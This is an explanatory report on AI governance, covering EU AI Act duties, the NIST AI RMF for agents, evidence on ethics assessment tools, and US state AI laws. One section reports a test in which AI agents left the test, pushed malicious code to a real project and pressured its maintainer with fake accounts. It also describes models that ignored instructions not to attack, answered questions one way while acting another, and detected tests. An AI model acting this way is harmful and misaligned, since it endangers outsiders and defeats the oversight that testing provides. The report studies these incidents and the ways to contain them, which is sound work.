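The EU scales its duties for general-purpose models by capability, using the amount of computation in training as a rough first proxy. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The French consultancy inno3 estimates that about a dozen suppliers have passed that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

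Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, so the rule is easy to apply. But better data or training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. Capability also depends on how much computing power a model uses after training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents' measured capability changes when tests allow them more computing power. The Commission can therefore extend the systemic-risk category to other models, and a developer can try to rebut the presumption.

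Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can choose to sign, offers one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter sets out roughly these steps:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It always has to consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
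2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
3. It evaluates the model to find out which tier it is in, and leaves a margin for error.
4. It applies safeguards to match and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Including a tier the model hasn't reached makes the developer plan safeguards before they are needed. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that signatories commit to repeating the assessment throughout the model's lifecycle. They also commit to continue development, sale or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This condition resembles NIST's stop rule and has the same weakness, since the developer defines both the tiers and what is acceptable.

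The main difference is that an authority can challenge the answer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### One model, two products

Suppose the same model runs the recipe helper and the company agent, and in one task out of 10,000 it departs from its instructions in a harmful way. The recipe helper has 50,000 conversations a day, so it gives about five harmful answers a day, and many cooks will notice a strange one. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, so it goes wrong about once every five days, but it may pay a fraudster or delete customer records before anyone checks. It is therefore sensible to scale effort by use, which puts most of it into the agent.

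The company can also limit the damage without changing the model. If the agent needs approval for payments above $500 instead of $200,000, the largest payment it can make alone is 400 times smaller. The agent also needs a daily limit, because otherwise it could still spend $200,000 in 400 payments.

Scaling by use works less well against deliberate misuse. The model behind the recipe helper can still write attack code, and somebody who gets around the instruction to discuss only food can ask for it. If 50 companies build on the model and 49 restrict it carefully, an attacker can go to the fiftieth. Scaling by capability works better here because the developer can block dangerous requests in every product. The drawback for the recipe company is that its helper may answer more slowly and occasionally refuse to discuss poisonous mushrooms.

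However, capability is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. A weak model would fall into the lowest tier for cyberattacks but would probably overlook the nuts in a sauce more often than a strong one. The developer's tier therefore can't replace the recipe company's own assessment. The developer and the company also need to consider what the model can access. If the recipe helper could order groceries with a user's bank card, it would need payment limits even though its purpose had hardly changed.

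Ee and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, so that no single one has to be perfect. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1% if they failed independently, but 10% if the same attacks got past all three. They cite a near-disaster in 1961, when a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. The accident disabled three of them, two because the aircraft broke up, and only the remaining one prevented a detonation. For the company agent, a filter on the model and a payment limit at the bank work well together, because a message that gets past the filter doesn't change the bank's limit.

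### Adapting the AI RMF to agents

Dhiman sees a widening gap between existing frameworks and agents, and reports community proposals for an agentic profile of the AI RMF. For an agent, the Map function would need to record tools, accounts and permissions as well as the purpose, and the company would have to update this record whenever it gave the agent new access. The Measure function would need to cover whole sequences of actions, since an agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means, such as using an employee's password.

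*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do such measurements. Evaluators would score an agent from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including safety and human oversight, and link the results to standards such as the AI RMF. The depth of testing would increase with both the model's capability and the risk of the deployment. Evaluators could also add tests for a particular use, such as checking whether a personal-care agent hands over to a human when the user is in distress.

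An agent would automatically score 0 for safety if its rate of unsafe actions reached 20%. That limit looks lenient. If the rate is measured per task, the company's agent could act unsafely in 399 of its 2,000 daily tasks without triggering the rule, although its ordinary score might still be poor. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework across different deployments.

### When a test reaches real people

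Testing an agent's sequences of actions requires letting it act, and in July 2026 such testing exposed outsiders to risk. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

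In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cyber test, agents acted outside the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 runs involved the company's model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring, and then stopped the runs within about an hour.

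The maintainer had never agreed to take part in the test, so for that person it amounted to a deployment without the safeguards of a public release. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Because the purpose of the testing had stayed the same, a rule that required a new assessment only for a new use would not have led to one.

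In AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated responses and no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, the model often answered that an attack would harm a real person. A company that vets an agent by asking it questions could therefore learn little about how it would act, even if it answers them all correctly.

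The team also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. The rate increased across three successive OpenAI models, which gives some support to scaling by capability. But the rate was far lower in Anthropic's later models than in Mythos 5, so a tier based on capability alone would miss large differences in behaviour. Part of that drop may be because the later models are better at detecting tests.

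Simulation protects outsiders but can make the results harder to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This is the right priority, even if it makes tests somewhat less realistic, because the people outside the test who could be harmed have no say in it.

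Organisations may not know that a test has reached the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. A misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, but the search missed a set of records containing the fourth, which dated from January and which Anthropic discovered only in August.

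### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The European Commission is looking into Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but the reported inquiry does not include the UK test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry in October. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's AI Office had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

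The companies' best legal defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests. There is a good reason for such an exemption, since developers who could be fined heavily when a test went wrong might test less, or avoid the realistic tests most likely to reveal danger.

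The opposing argument is based on Article 55, which, as Pistillo points out, also covers development before release. If the exemption covered everything before release, that part of Article 55 would have no effect. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could avoid this problem by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. It would then penalise poor precautions rather than the research itself.

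The exemption in Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. An agent's accidental escape into a real company's systems is hard to describe that way, although it seems to fit the phrase itself. The exemption is also much weaker if the model was already on sale when the test took place.

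### Who should carry the duty?

The case for putting the main duty on the developer is that only the developer can change the model for everyone. If 5,000 companies build on a model, one thorough set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs far less than 5,000 separate ones, and most of those companies lack the expertise to run them. The developer may also see patterns that no customer can. If an odd request appears once at each of 20 companies, it looks like a stray error to each company, but the developer, seeing all 20, may recognise an organised attack.

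The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it knows the task, gives the agent its accounts and can take them away. A developer that was responsible for every use would probably protect itself by refusing whole subjects, which would hurt security staff who need to study attack code and doctors who ask about overdoses. A deployer that didn't have to pay for its agent's mistakes would also have less reason to limit the agent's payments.

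Both sides can cite the UK test. AISI acted much like a deployer when it allowed internet access, and a closed network would have protected the maintainer from any model. But in the later simulations, the models behaved very differently in the same kinds of scenarios. Deployers did not create those differences, and a typical customer could not have measured them.

The AI Act divides the duty roughly according to control. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on those models, and developers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for that use. This leaves a gap for agents outside the high-risk list. If the invoice agent ran on a model without systemic risk, the Act would not require the developer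 or the company to assess how much damage the agent could do. Other laws on privacy and security would still apply.

The two parties could close part of that gap by contract. The developer would disclose how often the model exceeded its instructions in tests, and the company would set the agent's permissions accordingly. If the model departed harmfully from its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, the company might let the agent pay small invoices alone. If the rate were one in 100, the company could expect 20 harmful departures a day and would do better to let the agent draft payments for a person to send.

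## Evidence on whether the guidelines change practice

Adoption of the guidelines is easier to measure than changes to AI systems or reductions in harm, but it is the weakest evidence about safety. An organisation can adopt one of the three guidelines without changing any of its AI systems, and a change to a system may not prevent any harm. For example, a hospital might complete ALTAI for its sepsis alert and file the answers without acting on them. Or it might adjust the alert because of those answers and still treat as many patients late as before.

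### How many organisations use them

In the second half of 2019, anyone who registered could test the first version of the expert group's assessment list. *Is your AI trustworthy?*, by the law firm Reed Smith, says more than 450 stakeholders had registered a few days before the pilot closed. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* says more than 350 took part, so perhaps a fifth of those who registered gave no feedback. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also drew on 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies. Most participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average organisation. Those who commented on the draft may also never have used the finished list.

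UNESCO developed two tools for putting its Recommendation into practice. One, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is used to assess how well a country's laws, institutions and technical capacity prepare it for ethical use of AI. In September 2024, 58 countries were carrying out this assessment, according to slides from the Asian Development Bank (2024). A country can complete it without anyone examining an AI system. Angola presented its results in June 2026, after a six-month study based on a questionnaire. allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) gives a score of more than 83%, which appears to add the 50.9% of indicators on which Angola was prepared to the 32.7% on which it was only partly prepared.

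The other tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, applies to individual systems and has far fewer documented uses. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public-sector laboratory at a Chilean university, piloted it with Bogotá's city government, five public bodies in Peru and a private firm in Paraguay.

Surveys suggest that many organisations have no formal process for managing AI risk. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide and found that 43% had not implemented a formal AI risk management framework (Risk & Insurance, *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*, 2026). In a survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, only 11% of respondents strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards when they introduce AI (ISACA, *Global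 survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). ISACA also found that the share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while 25% had no policy (BriefGlance, *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey*, 2026).

None of these figures is specific to the AI RMF, though Gallagher's gives a rough upper limit. If 43% of the businesses have no formal framework, at most 57% can have formally adopted NIST's, and some of that 57% will have chosen ISO/IEC 42001 or written their own. The true share could be 50% or 5%. Dhiman calls the AI RMF widely adopted but gives no count. Even a survey that asked about it by name would be hard to interpret, because NIST sets no minimum for what counts as adoption.

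### What teams changed

Teams that used ALTAI responded to the results in very different ways. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes how a team assessed a system for interpreting X-rays, using a method based partly on ALTAI. The team showed radiologists and other specialists the system's prediction with an explanation of it, and found that they did not fully trust the two together. The team went back to the first phase of development to make the system more reliable, and ruled out real-world use until trust improved.

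ALTAI's questions alone might not have led to that decision. The interface made clear that the output came from an AI, and the team considered this fully consistent with ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight. The team found the problem only when it asked the specialists for their ratings. Those ratings don't measure the system's accuracy, since specialists can distrust a system that is usually right.

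*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports a much weaker response. The team scored AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays, on ALTAI's seven requirements. Human agency and oversight scored lowest, at 3.66, followed by societal and environmental well-being, at 3.75. To improve the lowest score, the team added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy. It also offered general reasons for reducing AI's environmental footprint, and decided that the other five requirements needed no changes. If an official used AgeX to decide whether a young migrant was a minor, the disclaimer would not make the estimate more accurate or give the migrant a way to contest it.

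Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They imagined a supplier developing it for a carmaker. In response to ALTAI's question about over-reliance, they suggested a dashboard light showing whether SMIRK was working in the conditions it was designed for. They also noticed that if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver's own braking leaves a record, but if it brakes for nothing, the supplier needs the driver to report it, for example with a button. Needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision, was the main hazard in their analysis, but the versions of SMIRK without a network connection had no way to send such reports.

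Some of ALTAI's questions, such as those about users mistaking a system for a person or growing attached to it, did not apply to SMIRK because it does not talk to drivers. Borg and colleagues also found that a supplier can't address the larger questions about society and the environment alone, and that the questions on technical robustness would benefit from references to existing safety standards. They recommended separate versions for different stages of development, adaptations for particular industries, and the removal of duplicate questions. *E-LENS* (2025) also criticises ALTAI for lacking recommendations companies can act on. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lets organisations choose the relevant parts and add their own, which saves time on questions that don't apply but also makes it easy to skip awkward ones.

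In the Latin American pilots, the Ethical Impact Assessment typically took one or two sessions of about half a day each, or roughly three to six person-days for a team of six. Participants told the organisers that the assessment started conversations about responsible AI that their institutions had not been having. In Bogotá, it raised questions about how the city's chatbot, Chatico, managed citizens' data and whether anyone was supervising it adequately. Teams wanted plainer language, an online version, and modules so they could concentrate on the most relevant subjects.

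Apolitical notes that there is no detailed published record of what the institutions changed afterwards. The clearest result is that UNESCO is using the teams' recommendations to revise the assessment itself. Similarly, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tested a different government tool, a draft AI impact assessment, in 21 agencies and planned to use the findings to update it. Such pilots are good evidence that officials can complete an assessment, but not that citizens get a safer service.

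Outsiders can use these tools too. Isaifan, Tawalbeh and Hasna turned UNESCO's assessment into 18 indicators for evaluating AI education platforms. A school could use a similar method to compare products before buying one, though the developers would not be obliged to fix any problems the school found.

The published cases probably overstate how much the guidelines change ordinary practice. Most come from researchers with an interest in the method, and companies that fill in a checklist and change nothing have little reason to write about it.

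### Whether fewer people come to harm

None of these studies compares the harm caused by organisations that follow the guidelines with the harm caused by similar organisations that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult, mainly because organisations choose whether to follow the guidelines. Suppose AI systems harm 2 in 1,000 patients at careful hospitals and 4 in 1,000 at careless ones. If only the careful hospitals adopt the AI RMF, a researcher will find half the rate of harm among adopters even if the framework has no effect.

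Better monitoring can hide an improvement. Suppose a hospital's AI systems harm 100 patients a year and staff notice 20 of these cases. After the hospital adopts the AI RMF, the true number falls to 70, but staff notice 42. Recorded harms have more than doubled, although actual harms have fallen by 30%. A hospital that doesn't look for harms may record none. In a preview of its poll, ISACA (2026) reported that only 43% of respondents had high confidence in their organisation's ability to investigate and explain a serious AI incident. Public incident databases don't solve this problem, because they lack figures on how much AI systems are used.

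Serious harms are also so rare that measuring a change in them takes very large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% of cases to 0.8%, researchers need about 35,000 cases in each group, and more if cases within the same organisation tend to resemble each other.

A government could overcome many of these problems by introducing Ethical Impact Assessments in its agencies in random order, using the agencies still waiting as the control group. Outside auditors could check randomly chosen decisions at every agency in the same way, so that an agency's own monitoring would not affect the count. Even then, the result would apply only to assessments carried out about as thoroughly as those in the trial. Testing a single safeguard, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, is much easier because researchers can randomly assign individual people to it.

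### Legal and commercial incentives

Organisations have a stronger reason to follow voluntary guidelines if doing so protects them in court or helps them win contracts. Colorado's AI law, the General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It offered a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations.

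To use the defence, the insurance publisher IRMI explains, a company had to discover and fix the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The company had to prove both to the state's attorney general, and the defence didn't protect it against claims under other laws.

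This incentive was well designed because it rewarded companies for looking for their own faults, which otherwise mostly brings costs. But NIST wrote the AI RMF as a set of outcomes that organisations can choose from, so it was unclear how a company would prove that it complied.

Nobody got to test the defence, because Colorado replaced the law before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, has no affirmative defences and doesn't require impact assessments or risk management programmes. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027.

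Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may still use governance frameworks after the repeal. Under the new law, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to their fault and can't shift it to each other by contract, so each has a reason to keep evidence that it took care. Researchers could check this law firm's prediction. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* suggests that many companies had already adopted procedures to meet the June deadline and may now be deciding whether to keep them. If most drop them, the legal duty was probably their main reason for having them.

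Texas has had a similar defence since 1 January 2026, but law firms describe its requirements differently. According to DLA Piper (2025), a company can avoid liability either by discovering a violation through testing or by substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence, which requires the company both to discover the violation itself and to substantially comply with a framework. On DLA Piper's reading, a company that substantially complies with a framework could avoid liability for a violation it never looked for. The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal revision could change what the state defence requires.

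Buyers can give suppliers a reason to follow the guidelines without any new law. Dhiman reports that the AI RMF is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Borg and colleagues expected carmakers to start requiring assessments such as ALTAI from their suppliers. If buyers ask only for a completed form, suppliers will learn to produce one. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. A buyer would do better to ask for test results and a list of what the supplier changed.

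### The charge of "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the HLEG, made one of the harshest criticisms of its Guidelines. In an April 2019 article in *Der Tagesspiegel*, he accused the industry of "ethics washing", or promoting ethical debate to distract the public and to prevent or delay binding rules. He complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He also considered "trustworthy AI" a marketing story, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Even so, he thought the Guidelines were the best text of their kind in the world.

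Defenders can reply that Europe did pass a binding law, the AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems draw on the Guidelines. If companies hoped voluntary principles would prevent this, they failed. Metzinger's supporters can point out that providers of recruitment software won't have to meet those requirements until December 2027, more than eight years after the Guidelines appeared. But missing technical standards explain part of that delay, and nobody knows whether Europe would have legislated sooner without the Guidelines.

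The guidelines also gave engineers and lawmakers a common vocabulary. Borg and colleagues used the expert group's term "human on the loop" to describe how people would oversee SMIRK, and Colorado's legislators relied on NIST's definition of red teaming. Shared terms make contracts and laws easier to write, but they can also make a weak response to the guidelines sound rigorous.

Metzinger's charge is therefore more convincing about individual organisations than about European policy as a whole. An outsider can check it by asking which decision an assessment changed. The X-ray team's assessment led it to hold back a system, while the AgeX team's led only to a disclaimer.
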